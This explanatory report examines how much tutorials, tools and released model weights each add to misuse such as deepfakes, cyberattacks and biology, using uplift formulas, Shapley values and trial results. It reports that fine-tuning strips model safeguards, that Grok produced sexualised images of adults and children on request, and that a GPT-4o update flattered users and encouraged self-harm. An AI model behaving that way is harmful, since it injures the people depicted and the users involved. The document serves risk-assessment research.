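# Measuring how much tutorials, tools and model weights each help people do harm

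## What tutorials, tools and model weights each give a user

Marginal uplift is how much more a person can do with one added resource than with what they already had. In the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI), that resource may be know-how, ready-made software or the AI model itself. Different people supply these resources, and they spread by different routes. A company that builds a model can publish some of them and withhold others, so it matters how much each contributes. Researchers have studied this question in sexual deepfakes, malicious software and biosecurity.

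Deepfakes are the simplest example. A man with no technical training has a photo from the social media page of a woman he knows, and he wants a fake nude image of her.

The weights of an image model, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, are a large file that does nothing by itself. To use them, a person also needs software to run the model, a suitable computer and some idea of how to set it all up. This fits what happened after August 2022, when a developer released the weights of an image generator good enough to produce photorealistic pictures. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, judge that the model was not very accessible by itself, and that early abuse mostly produced images of celebrities. Wider misuse came with the software that hobbyists and researchers built around it. Some of that software arrived within weeks, though, so the sequence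 is weak evidence of how much misuse the weights alone would have allowed.

A user with a tutorial knows what to do but still has to do it. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied an anonymous forum where some people request images and others make them. In 3,661 threads they found links to only two complete guides, neither of which required a background in machine learning. A user following either guide would still need a model to run.

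An app does nearly all of the work for the user. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a user who uploads a yearbook photo or a social media post and has a fake image within minutes. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports over 200 dedicated tools of this kind. A user could also ask a stranger to make the image. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, the people who make requests generally lack the skill, while those who answer them have the models, hardware and know-how.

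A mainstream chatbot might well refuse a user's request, but this is not guaranteed. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, obtained thousands of sexualised images of adults and children simply by asking.

### The layers and hosted access

Tutorials, tools and weights are the three layers that someone can release. A tutorial is know-how in a form others can follow, such as a guide, a video, a manual or advice on a forum, where a lot of teaching happens in conversation. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, separate "knowledge providers", who write guides and help newcomers when something goes wrong, from "tool providers", who build or distribute the software. They followed 71 forum users who moved from other roles into posting fake images, and 40 of them had dealt with a knowledge provider first. This only suggests that teaching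 helped, because people who are keen to learn will seek out teachers anyway, and the 71 come from the small minority who kept a username on a forum where over 95% of posts were anonymous.

A tool is packaged software or a service that does the technical work for its user. It may be an app, a kit or an agent, which is a program that carries out a multi-step task largely by itself.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) uses the same definition and notes that a developer can release weights without the training data or the code.

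With hosted access, the model runs on its provider's servers, so every request goes through the provider and the user receives only the result. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes access through a web page or chat window from access through an API, which lets a customer's own program send the requests. Researchers can learn more through an API. Both kinds of access fall in the middle of a six-step scale from fully closed to fully open systems.

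Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it does a narrow job better or behaves differently. The resulting fine-tuned variant is either a full copy of the model or a small add-on to it, and its maker can share it with people who could not have made it themselves.

Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that a developer trained into the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make this laborious. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data has also weakened safeguards by accident.

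### Skill, reach, oversight and reversal

Users need the most skill to work with model weights, much less to follow a tutorial, and much less again to use a tool. The equipment they need depends on where the model runs. Someone who uses an app or a chatbot needs only a phone, because the computing happens elsewhere. Someone who runs a model at home needs a machine with enough memory to hold it, and the amount varies a great deal between models. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that many leading image generators could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. Cui and colleagues say that a typical video model requires 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 8 for an image model, and think this keeps video generation out of reach for many people.

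How many people a model reaches depends heavily on how much skill it takes to use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. It is a safe guess that almost none of them could set up a model themselves. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Downloads can't be compared directly with users, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or an app with many users.

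Whether anyone can monitor users depends mostly on where the model runs. A provider of hosted access can log requests, limit their number and block accounts. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see users' requests by default. Nobody can tell who has read a tutorial and acted on it, but the forums where people trade advice are often public, so researchers can study them. Nobody else sees how people use software on their own computers. The operator of a web app can see what its users do, but has no wish to stop them if the app is designed to make fake nude images of people.

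Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases, one that the company could reverse and one that it could not. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. If gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, had shown the same fault, the company could have published a corrected model but could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise says that a host can give everyone a fix at once, while a fix to an open-weight model works only where people choose to install it.

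Deletion also does little to limit access. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the sexual fine-tuned variants shared by forum members had disappeared from their original hosting site at least once but could still be downloaded elsewhere. Tutorials seem more likely to be lost, since many of the guides that Medeiros and colleagues inspected had gone offline by the time they submitted their paper. But in one exchange they reproduce, a newcomer asks for a missing guide and another user posts a saved copy. People who have already learned from a guide also keep that knowledge after it is taken down.

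Hosted access is easier to restrict, but a provider has to restrict every way of reaching the model. On 9 January 2026 the social network X limited the Grok chatbot on its platform to paying subscribers. Ding and colleagues report that journalists then found non-paying users could still use the same model through Grok's own website and mobile app.

Kapoor and colleagues had already gathered most of these differences into five properties that set open-weight models apart from closed ones:

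- broader access
- greater customizability
- the ability to adapt and run the model on local hardware
- no way for the developer to rescind access
- no way for the developer to monitor or moderate use

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still uses this list. The properties can also be useful. For example, local use lets a hospital run a model without sending patients' records to another company. The properties are not absolute, either. Some customers run open-weight models on a specialist hosting service, which knows what models it is serving, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with that service. And where the provider of a closed model offers fine-tuning, customers can weaken that model's safeguards too.

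### A released component is not yet an accessible one

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that the debate over open and closed models has focused on whether a component is available and neglected whether people can use it. They divide access into three parts. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run a component. Technical usability covers interfaces, documentation and the skill a user needs. Utility is whether the component's capabilities suit the user's purpose, for instance whether it works in the user's language or handles images as well as text.

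The paper's main example of resourcing is Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open-weight language model from Meta. In early 2025, running it locally required at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at reduced numerical precision, or twelve at the original precision with the longest inputs. At about $25,000 each, the chips cost $200,000 or $300,000, before servers and electricity. Although anyone could download the model, hardly any private individuals could run it. These figures are now dated, and they were never typical of open-weight models, since the same paper mentions small versions of another leading model that ran on a personal computer.

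The axes also show where the man with the photograph gets stuck. If he has the weights of an image generator, resourcing is no great obstacle, since he may already own a good enough computer. Utility is a partial obstacle, because a general image model is poor at depicting a particular person until someone fine-tunes it. He gets stuck on usability, which an app supplies. With the largest language models, the order may well be reversed, and a skilled user may fail for lack of hardware.

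### Hazards and the access ratchet

Each layer also brings in different people. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes between kinds of hazard that published research can create. A product hazard is software that people can use directly for harm. It mainly adds people with very little skill, such as "script kiddies" who run other people's hacking programs but could not write their own, and people with weak motives, who would do it for fun but not if it took much effort. A data hazard is detailed information or output that makes harm possible, such as a blueprint, code or a trained model. It helps people who have some technical ability but no first-rate researchers to call on. An attention hazard is an idea that draws notice, such as using a cloned voice for fraud. It adds people who had not thought of it.

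Tools are clearly product hazards. Model weights belong in the same category as blueprints, because the holder must still know how to use them. Tutorials are harder to classify. A technical manual is a data hazard, but it also shows that the task can be done, and a guide for complete beginners draws in much the same people as an app.

An uplift trial that recruits trained programmers will miss most of what a product adds, because they could have managed without the product.

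Ovadya and Whittlestone then ask how a capability leads to actual harm. Malicious people have to know about it and believe in it. Whether they can use it depends on the skills they can hire, how easily they can reproduce or modify the system, and whether it fits into something they already do. They will drop it if they don't find it worthwhile. A capability becomes much harder to deal with as it moves along this path. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this process the access ratchet because wider access can seldom be undone.

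Their examples come from the tools of the time. A technique for altering a person's facial expressions on video had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, and they thought this made harmful use vastly less likely. By contrast, researchers had been able to make good synthetic faces for over a year before websites let anyone generate them with one click. These examples are anecdotes, without counts of harm before and after a product appeared. They do show why a lack of misuse so far is weak reassurance, because the capability may simply not have been made easy to use yet.

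The ratchet is a reason for people who publish to treat release as several separate decisions. Ovadya and Whittlestone sort the options by what is released, when and to whom.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| What | a system ready to run; one that others can modify; source code; training data; a trained model; a paper or concept; ideas for harmful uses |
| When | at once; on a set date; after regular reviews of the risk; after an outside event, such as a replication by someone else; in stages of increasing power |
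| To whom | the public; people who apply and pass a case-by-case check; people or organisations with an audited safety level; groups of researchers who trust one another |

Most of these can be combined, and staged release has since become the best known. People disagree about whether any of them work. Some think holding back is futile where the incentives are strong and the barriers low, because somebody will reproduce the capability anyway. Others reply that a delay is worthwhile if defenders use the time. Ovadya and Whittlestone take no side, but they acknowledge that restricting research raises hard problems. For example, two publications that each look harmless may be dangerous in combination, and a researcher who hasn't agreed to any restrictions can publish what everyone else withheld.

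### Where the layers run together

In practice, these categories overlap. A chatbot is a tool, but when a user asks it how to do something, its answer is a tutorial, and the user can ask follow-up questions. Solaiman and colleagues cite reports of attackers who consulted popular chatbots in this way. The same hosted system can give one person instructions and produce finished output for another.

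Hosted access and open weights also overlap. Companies other than Meta run its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on their own servers and sell access to it, so their customers don't need their own chips. In early 2025, access cost around $5 per million input tokens (fragments of words). The hosting companies, but not Meta, can monitor these customers and cut them off.

The abuse apps are the hardest to classify because such an app is purely a tool to its user, even though it might not exist without released weights. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer releases weights, other people fine-tune them and share the variants, and app makers build on the result. Outsiders can't easily check whether a given app was made this way, because the makers advertise that they use AI but don't specify the model. Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced the connection,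 so it is unknown how many of these apps are built on released weights.

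## How to define and calculate the contribution of one layer

To put a number on the marginal uplift of a layer, a researcher compares similar people with and without it:

uplift = success rate with the layer − success rate without it

An uplift figure means little unless its author states which people, task and baseline it refers to. The baseline is everything those people could already use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends describing a study by its AI system, outcome, population and point of comparison, because researchers use the word "uplift" for helpful gains, harmful gains and both at once.

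Analysts have the most freedom in choosing the baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues list several that AI developers could use: human performance on the task, the technology of an earlier year such as 2023, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's current one. A new model may give a large uplift over 2023 technology and none over a competitor's model from last month. Kapoor and colleagues add that the baseline can be hypothetical. For example, a developer choosing between open weights and hosted access needs to compare those two options, which requires checking how well the safeguards on hosted models work in practice.

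Even a baseline without AI is hard to create. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines now include AI, so a control group with ordinary internet access gets some AI help. Participants can also use a commercial chatbot at home after the day's session. Either problem will tend to make the measured uplift too small.

### From uplift to expected harm

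A higher success rate is only one way for a layer to increase harm. A simple formula has four factors:

expected harm = people who try × attempts each × success rate × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 people each try something twice, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does one unit of harm. The expected harm is 100 units. A tutorial that doubles the success rate raises it to 200. An app that leaves the success rate unchanged but increases the number of people to 10,000 raises it to 1,000. Together they raise it to 2,000, because the number of people and the success rate are multiplied.

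Running the weights on a home computer can increase the number of attempts, since no provider limits requests there. A fine-tuned variant that makes more convincing fakes may increase the harm per success. The factors can also move in opposite directions. An app may increase the number of attempts by attracting weakly motivated people, who may each do less harm. It is safer to apply the formula to each group separately and add up the results.

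*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses these four factors to model nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model starts from a baseline with little or no AI. Estimators judge how each factor would change as AI systems score higher on two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time raised the estimated risk. All four factors contributed and none dominated. The paper distinguishes efficacy uplift (more attacks succeed), volume uplift (attackers launch more of them) and target uplift (attackers can reach larger or better defended victims). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the same approach for AI risks in general.

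These results are structured guesses. Nine human experts estimated the uplift in one scenario, and language models acting as experts supplied estimates at scale. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the probability of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. This still makes layers harder to compare. A trial can measure the success rate, which the experts disagreed about less, but not how many people an app would tempt to try, because the researchers recruit the participants.

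### A worked example with three layers

This example uses invented numbers. A hundred novices each attempt the same task once, and the number who succeed depends on which layers they have.

| What the novices have | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Tutorial | 6 |
| Tool | 20 |
| Weights | 3 |
| Tutorial and tool | 30 |
| Tutorial and weights | 15 |
| Tool and weights | 40 |
| All three | 60 |

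All three layers together add 58 successes. The number due to the weights depends on what the novices already have. Adding the weights first raises successes from 2 to 3, an uplift of 1. Adding them after the tutorials and tools raises successes from 30 to 60, an uplift of 30. Two people could each quote one of these uplifts honestly and reach opposite conclusions about whether releasing weights is dangerous.

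The three layers' separate uplifts don't add up to their combined uplift of 58 successes. They sum to 23 when measured by adding each layer before the other two, and to 95 when measured by adding each layer after them.

The Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain among team members, avoids this problem by averaging what a layer adds over every order in which the layers could be combined. Three layers have six possible orders. The weights come first in two of them and add 1 each time. They follow only the tutorial in one order and add 9, and they follow only the tool in another and add 20. They come last in the remaining two and add 30 each time. Their average contribution is (1 + 1 + 9 + 20 + 30 + 30) ÷ 6, or about 15.2.

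| Layer | Uplift if added first | Uplift if added last | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 18 | 45 | 31.2 |
| Weights | 1 | 30 | 15.2 |
| Tutorial | 4 | 20 | 11.7 |

Before rounding, the averages sum to exactly 58. On this measure the tool contributes most, about twice as much as the weights.

The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide responsibility after the fact, but a poor guide to a release decision, because it averages over every order in which the layers could be added and a developer faces only one. If good tools and tutorials are already available, releasing the weights adds 30 successes, and the average of 15.2 is irrelevant. If neither exists, releasing the weights immediately adds 1 success, but the developer should also ask how soon someone will supply the tools and tutorials.

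The size of the uplift also depends on whether a study reports it as a difference or a ratio. The tool raises successes from 2 to 20 when it comes first and from 15 to 60 when it comes last, so its uplift is larger in last place as a difference (45 against 18) but larger in first place as a ratio (10 times against 4 times). Published studies use both forms. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists one that gave ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 for two Anthropic models. A ratio can look dramatic when hardly anyone succeeds, so readers also need the underlying success rates.

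### Complements and substitutes

Layers are complements when together they add more than the sum of what each adds alone. In the example, the tool alone adds 18 successes and the weights alone add 1, for a sum of 19, but together they add 38. The tutorial also complements each of them, but more weakly.

When layers are substitutes, the Shapley value instead overstates the effect of removing one. Suppose two equally good apps each raise successes from 2 to 20, and a novice who has both does no better than with one. Each app adds 18 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 9. Banning one would not reduce successes, because everyone would use the other.

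The same two layers can be complements for one person and substitutes for another. A beginner may need a tutorial to get a tool working, whereas an experienced programmer could do the job with either one. Williams and colleagues apply the idea to pairs of AI models. Companies sometimes argue that weakening their own safeguards is harmless if a rival already offers a model with the same capabilities and weaker safeguards. That argument holds only if, among other things, a criminal gains nothing by using both models. Williams and colleagues think that is unlikely, since models have different strengths.

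### The ranking depends on who is acting

Of 100 skilled people, again with invented numbers, 10 succeed unaided, 50 with the weights alone, and 55 with all three layers. The weights alone add 40 successes, compared with 1 among the novices. A tutorial and a tool then add 5 more, compared with 57 among the novices.

A developer who wants to know which layer to withhold therefore has to decide which people to worry about. If there are a million novices for every expert, the tool probably matters most, unless each expert does vastly more damage. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* similarly notes that the results of real trials depend on who participates and what resources the researchers give them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most laboratory studies to recruit college students, who are likely to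 be motivated and already familiar with AI. Their results don't necessarily apply to a professional criminal or to a teenager with an app.

### Why a single comparison is not enough

A factorial study tests every combination of the layers. With three layers, each present or absent, there are eight groups, one for each row of the table of successes. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups are alike on average and any large difference between them is probably due to the layers.

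The eight groups allow twelve comparisons in which only one layer changes, four for each layer. In the example, the weights add 1, 9, 20 or 30, depending on what else the novices have. A trial with two groups yields at most one of these twelve comparisons. If it compares novices who have nothing with novices who have everything, it yields the total of 58 but can't show how much each layer contributed. Most of the biology trials make a single comparison between two groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, compares a group with the internet and a group with language models. This is a sensible way to test whether a chatbot helps, but it can't separate the contributions of tutorials, tools and weights.

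Factorial studies need fewer participants than they seem to, because every participant contributes to the estimate for every layer. Half of them have the weights and half don't, regardless of which other layers they have. In the example, comparing the two halves for each layer gives 31 for the tool, 15 for the weights and 11.5 for the tutorial, close to the Shapley values. Detecting that two layers are complements is harder, because measuring their interaction as precisely as the average effect of one layer takes roughly four times as many participants.

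Few trials have many participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists laboratory studies with eight and ten participants, barely enough to put one person in each of eight groups. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* explains that trials are small because someone must watch the participants throughout, for safety and to collect data, and because the protocols take a long time to design. It concludes that cost puts a hard limit on how much such trials can contribute to routine risk assessment.

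Some of the eight groups would also be artificial. People arrive with knowledge that researchers can't remove, so the "nothing" group always has some know-how. The weights-only group would need some software, because a model can't run without it. Researchers would have to decide how much basic software to include with the weights, and the measured uplift of the tool would depend on that decision.

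### What the user touches and what it depends on

The worked example counts only what each user has directly. A novice with an app belongs to the tool-only group, in which 20 out of 100 succeed. But the app needs a model, and the app's developer may have used released weights. If nobody could have built the app without those weights, withholding them would have cut successes from 20 to 2. The weights would then be necessary for 18 successes among people who have never downloaded a model, although giving the weights directly to novices adds only 1 success.

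How many of the 18 successes are due to the release depends on what app makers would have done without it. If there was a 50% chance that somebody would have built an equally good app on a hosted model or an older technique, the release added 9 successes on average. Adding these 9 to the tool's own uplift of 18 would count them twice, once for the tool and once for the release.

The evidence is mixed on whether released model weights contributed to nudification apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. Kapoor and colleagues mention a bot on a messaging service that had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020, two years before the release of a photorealistic image generator's weights. Such services can evidently exist without modern open models. But they also cite a 2023 report by the research firm Graphika as showing that open models drove the later growth in the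 services' use. This is hard to reconcile with Ding and colleagues' statement that they know of no study tracing the apps back to released weights. A factorial trial wouldn't settle this question, because participants would use a finished app and their results would be the same whatever model it ran on. Answering it requires investigating the apps themselves or finding a natural experiment in which weights become available at a known time.

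### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues turned this sort of reasoning into a framework for assessing open-weight models, based on the way computer security specialists analyse threats. They define marginal risk as the extra risk to society compared with closed models, older technology or another reference point. An analysis should go through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
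2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what open models add to the existing risk despite the existing defences.
5. Assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, with new defences as well as old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The first three steps fix the group, the task and the baseline, and the fourth is the subtraction. The list includes defences because greater capability doesn't always lead to more harm. For instance, an AI model may write fraudulent emails faster than a person, but a spam filter may catch the emails from both.

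Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier analyses, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. By their scoring, four contained no evidence of marginal risk. A paper on biological weapons, for example, didn't compare what an open model could tell people with what they could find on the internet. Ovadya and Whittlestone's paper, which introduced the access ratchet, was also incomplete, with partial marks on several steps.

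The only complete analysis was a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material by Thiel and colleagues. As a baseline, they found that less than 1% of the material on dedicated forums was photorealistic and computer-generated. They also described the existing legal and technical defences, and presented evidence that most of the computer-generated material came from one family of open image models.

An incomplete analysis may be right about the danger, but it can't show by itself that open models increased it. Seven papers, one per topic, are also a small sample, and some weren't intended to compare open models with anything. But the problem seems to have persisted. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* said in November 2026 that most evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against existing tools.

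### Two verdicts from February 2024

Kapoor and colleagues then used the framework themselves on two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers already had tools for this, including programs that feed software many unusual inputs until it fails. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated the work with open models. Closed models offered similar help, and their providers would struggle to block it because requests to find flaws in code usually have an innocent purpose. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. The researchers stated that they were assuming this advantage would last and that better models wouldn't dramatically change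 the balance between attack and defence. Their judgment didn't cover writing malware, which they said needed its own analysis.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of intimate deepfakes to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop and, later, with face-swapping software. Open models added variants fine-tuned on a specific person, which non-experts could use far more easily than Photoshop. Users could also easily get round an open model's restrictions, whereas the developer of a closed model could enforce them. There were already documented victims, and defence looked difficult because nobody could recall the models. Kapoor and colleagues still thought that platforms could and should crack down on variants made specifically for this abuse.

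Both verdicts date from February 2024, and the one on vulnerabilities is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported two years later that AI agents can find previously unknown software flaws, and Murray and colleagues cite cases from 2025 in which AI meaningfully helped people carry out cyberattacks. These findings weaken much of the original reasoning, but they don't necessarily mean that open weights carry a high marginal risk, because many of the strongest systems are closed and defenders use these agents too. According to Bengio and colleagues, a Google agent reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting a flaw in 2025. The vulnerability verdict needs to be reassessed with current models, and the assumption that defenders stay ahead needs evidence.

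The deepfake verdict has held up better, but one of its comparisons now looks weaker. Kapoor and colleagues said that developers of closed models can enforce restrictions, but the thousands of sexualised images that people obtained from Grok in the winter of 2025–26 show that a company may not do so effectively. Open weights add a lot of risk compared with a well-guarded hosted model, but they may add much less compared with a poorly guarded one that anybody can use from a phone.

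The framework's authors acknowledge that it doesn't weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release one. They also acknowledge that it can't account for kinds of misuse nobody has thought of yet.

### The boiling frog objection

Comparing each release with what is already available can miss a gradual build-up of risk. Each new model may add only a little, but many small additions can lead to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted in a single step. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario.

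Suppose that each of ten successive models raises the success rate of some crime by half a percentage point, starting from 2%. Each developer compares its model with the previous one and finds the difference negligible, but by the tenth model the rate is 7%, three and a half times what it was. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* attributes this problem to the choice of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, stays fixed, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available and so rises with every release. The paper found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

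OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes this approach as "based on a moving target". Within weeks, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open-weight models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. Each such model becomes part of the baseline against which the next developer compares its own.

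Competition can make this worse. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that strict safeguards on their own models do less to reduce the total risk if a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. This is logical up to a point, but a company has to judge its rival's model and safeguards from outside, and the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for everyone. A criminal may also not know about the rival's model, or may find it harder to use.

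*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the concept of marginal risk. If ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total increase is about 10%, even though each company can call its own share small. A company can also get a large increase past any test of marginal risk by splitting it into smaller steps. People also don't normally accept "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse for endangering others.

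A commenter under the post gave an example in which three reckless developers create an 89% risk of catastrophe, but the third adds less than 3 percentage points to the risk from the other two. The commenter meant it as a correction to the post's arithmetic, and the correction is valid. The example also shows the trouble with measuring substitutes this way, because each developer's marginal contribution is tiny when the others would probably cause the catastrophe anyway.

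The main reply to the boiling frog objection is that risk needn't accumulate, because defences can improve too. Kapoor and colleagues include this in their fifth step and expect marginal risk to change as both models and defences develop. If companies stop accepting a familiar voice on the phone as proof of identity, the next voice-cloning model will be less useful to fraudsters than the last. Bengio and colleagues describe many defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping offline backups, but they found little concrete evidence of how well these work against AI-related harm. They also regard the balance between attack and defence as uncertain. The reply therefore shows that the increments in risk can't simply be added up, but it gives developers no grounds for assuming that defences will keep pace.

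A developer can avoid part of the problem by measuring each model against both a fixed baseline and the latest models. The fixed baseline tracks the total change, and the comparison with the latest models shows what a particular release adds. Both results can change after release, because people can fine-tune the model or build better tools for it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends explicit triggers for new evaluations.

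### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether attackers or defenders gain more when researchers publish something that could help both. They were responding to AI researchers' habit of borrowing arguments from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later.

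On the attackers' side, the effect of publication depends on whether they can use the knowledge and whether they would have got it anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

The zone differs from layer to layer. A new scientific insight mainly helps experts who had almost reached it themselves. Code helps people with less skill, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model. If a finished program does everything, the zone extends down to people with hardly any skill. In the worked example, the novices with weights alone fall below the zone for weights, and the skilled people are in the middle of it.

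Defenders may also already know what is published, or be unable to use it. The benefit to them also depends on how many people will work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere. For software flaws, these factors favor defenders. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines.

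In other fields, publishing dangerous research helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing nuclear weapons research in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone survive them.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no update can change that quickly. Software that detects AI-generated material may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it on phone calls could mean monitoring everyone's conversations. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good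 to security in a significant fraction of cases, and will do so more often than publishing computer security research. They rely on examples rather than counts of attacks, and they leave out the other benefits of open research, which may outweigh the harm.

Their reasoning fits the two verdicts of Kapoor and colleagues well. A defender who learns of a software flaw can fix it, but a woman whose photos are online has no equivalent way to prevent fake nudes. Detection is of limited use to her, since a fake nude can humiliate her even when everyone knows it is fake.

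But the two papers disagree about the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues think it should be what people can already find. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the arguments that someone else will soon publish the same thing and that a paper adds little to the existing literature, and should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Disregarding those arguments is wrong when forecasting what one release will do, because a tenth copy of a freely available model changes very little. It makes more sense as a rule for a whole field, since the first nine developers may each have used the same excuse.

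## Trials of know-how in biology

Most trials in biology compare people who have only the internet with people who also have one or more large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Both groups can read textbooks and scientific papers, search old forum threads and watch videos of laboratory work, so the difference between their results shows what interactive advice adds to tutorials. Unlike a video, a model can answer a follow-up question or comment on a photo of a failed experiment.

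The trials measure little besides know-how, because participants use the models through a chat window and never handle their weights or set up specialised software. Other tests cover AI agents that operate biological software.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit Active Site, is the largest published trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences, so "novice" here means someone without laboratory practice, who may well know some biology.

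Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could spend up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory attempting five standard tasks. Three of these, the core tasks, together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, although participants handled only low-risk materials. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions.

In the trial, 76 people were randomly assigned to the internet group and 77 to the LLM group. The LLM group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the success rates for each task.

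| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up task | 78% | 82% |
| First core task | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% |
| Extension task | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues had decided in advance that the main result would be how many people completed all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group did, and four in the LLM group. The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, the LLM group would do at least this well about three times in four.

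Nine successes are too few to show whether LLMs helped, since they are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate to a quarter and with LLMs multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that LLM access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though a slight disadvantage is possible and a tripling is unlikely. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the test they had registered beforehand.

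The LLM group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the LLM group completed 21 of them. On the first core task, the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. This progress matters much more if people given more than eight weeks would eventually finish than if both groups would get stuck at the same difficult step. The trial was too short to tell which would happen.

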